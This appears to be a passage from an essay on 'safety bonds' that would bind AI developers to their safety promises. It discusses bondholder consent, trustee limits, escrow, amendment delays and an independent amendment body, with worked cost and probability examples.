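Lenders have a similar problem with accounting rules, which can change during a loan and push a healthy borrower over an agreed debt limit. Many loan agreements therefore measure debt under the rules in force at signing. But accounting rules come from an independent board. Gallagher suggests that AI needs a similar board, and a bond could more safely follow that board's rule changes than the developer's own.

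### Making it harder to let the developer off

One way to block a deal is to require many people to consent to it. Section 316(b) of the US Trust Indenture Act of 1939 does this for publicly issued corporate bonds. With narrow exceptions, a company can't take away a holder's right to be paid on the due date without that holder's consent, even if all the others agree.

Section 316(b) of the US Trust Indenture Act generally requires a bondholder's consent before that holder's right to payment can be taken away, but a majority of holders can usually waive a company's other promises. A safety bond with many holders would therefore need to require each holder's consent to waive the safety promise too. In *Marblegate v. Education Management* (2017), a company had planned to move its assets beyond the reach of holders who refused a deal, and a federal appeals court held that section 316(b) protected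 the holders' legal right to payment but not their practical ability to collect. A safety bond should therefore also keep the money with a bank or escrow agent.

If 100 holders each had to approve the early release, any one of them could demand most of the $200 million gain, and the deal would probably collapse. But the same requirement would probably block many sensible changes too. If each holder independently has a 2 per cent chance of refusing a good amendment, the chance that at least one refuses is 87 per cent.

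A simpler solution is to give the trustee no power to let the developer off. The trust's founding document could forbid the trustee to sell permission, settle a claim or accept money from the developer. A charitable trust is particularly suitable because its beneficiary is the public, so no small group could sign away the public's rights. In the United States, state attorneys general can usually sue trustees who break the trust's terms.

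However, a trustee can let a developer off by missing the deadline for a claim, or by asking the panel a question that it knows will get a harmless answer. To guard against this, the bond could let any of three separate organisations bring a claim. If each has an independent 50 per cent chance of failing to act, the chance that all three fail is 12.5 per cent. The expected loss from breaking a promise backed by $1 billion then rises from $189 million with one organisation to about $331 million with three, enough to deter a breach worth $300 million to the developer. The three would need different funders and staff, because organisations friendly to the same developer might all fail to act.

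Automatic payment is a stronger safeguard, because the bank pays on the panel's certificate without needing the trust's consent. But the developer and the trust could still agree to cancel the bank's guarantee before the ruling, or the trust could quietly return the money afterwards. The terms should require the panel's signature for any cancellation and forbid refunds without an order from the panel or a court.

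Public notice and a delay before any amendment would also help, because a delay discourages requests made to win a race more than those made for lasting reasons. Suppose the early release is worth $300 million today, but $50 million less for each month the developer waits. After a six-month delay, permission would be worth nothing, whereas a developer that wants to replace a badly designed test would still benefit from the change. The delay shouldn't apply to changes that make the developer more cautious, and urgent security fixes would need a faster procedure.

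### When the promise turns out to be wrong

The better these protections work, the more harm a bad promise can do. Anthropic's first policy required stronger safeguards for models that could replicate and adapt on their own. A year later, the company concluded that the level of ability it had chosen didn't justify those safeguards. A bond tied to the first version could have forced it to spend heavily on protection against the wrong danger.

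Other complaints about old promises are weaker. Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible". That doesn't make it a mistake to promise to stop until such security exists, because a developer can always stop. Anthropic's stronger argument is that stopping alone might leave the least careful developers ahead. If that is right, the bond could hold the developer to its promise to stop only while named competitors have similar bonds in force. An outsider could check that far more easily than the strength of the competitors' safety measures.

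An independent body could decide whether to amend a promise. Suppose that 30 per cent of developers' requests are justified, that refusing a justified request wastes $200 million, and that granting an unjustified one causes an expected $2 billion of harm to the public.

| Rule | Average cost per request |
|---|---|
| Refuse every request | $60 million |
| Grant every request | $1.4 billion |
| A body that grants 90% of justified requests and 5% of unjustified ones | $76 million |
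| A body that grants 90% of justified requests and 2% of unjustified ones | $34 million |

With so much at stake, a body that grants one in 20 unjustified requests does worse than a rule against any changes. To match that rule, it would have to grant only about one in 26. The developer could also keep asking. If six unjustified requests each had an independent 5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is 26 per cent. The terms should therefore limit the developer to perhaps one request a year about each promise, unless important new evidence appears.

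In the United States, medical researchers generally can't change an approved trial on human subjects until an ethics board agrees, except to remove an immediate hazard to participants. An amendment body for a safety bond could follow the same rule. The developer would have to show that the public would be at least as safe under a replacement promise, and the body would publish the evidence. The old promise would stay in force until the body decided, and an amendment would never excuse an earlier breach.

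The body's members should be independent of both the developer and the trust, since those two might want the same change. The panel that rules on breaches has the right expertise, but after finding a breach it might be tempted to soften the promise for next time, and after approving an amendment it might be reluctant to admit that the new promise was too weak. Appointing separate members would avoid this, but it would require more specialists in a field that has few.
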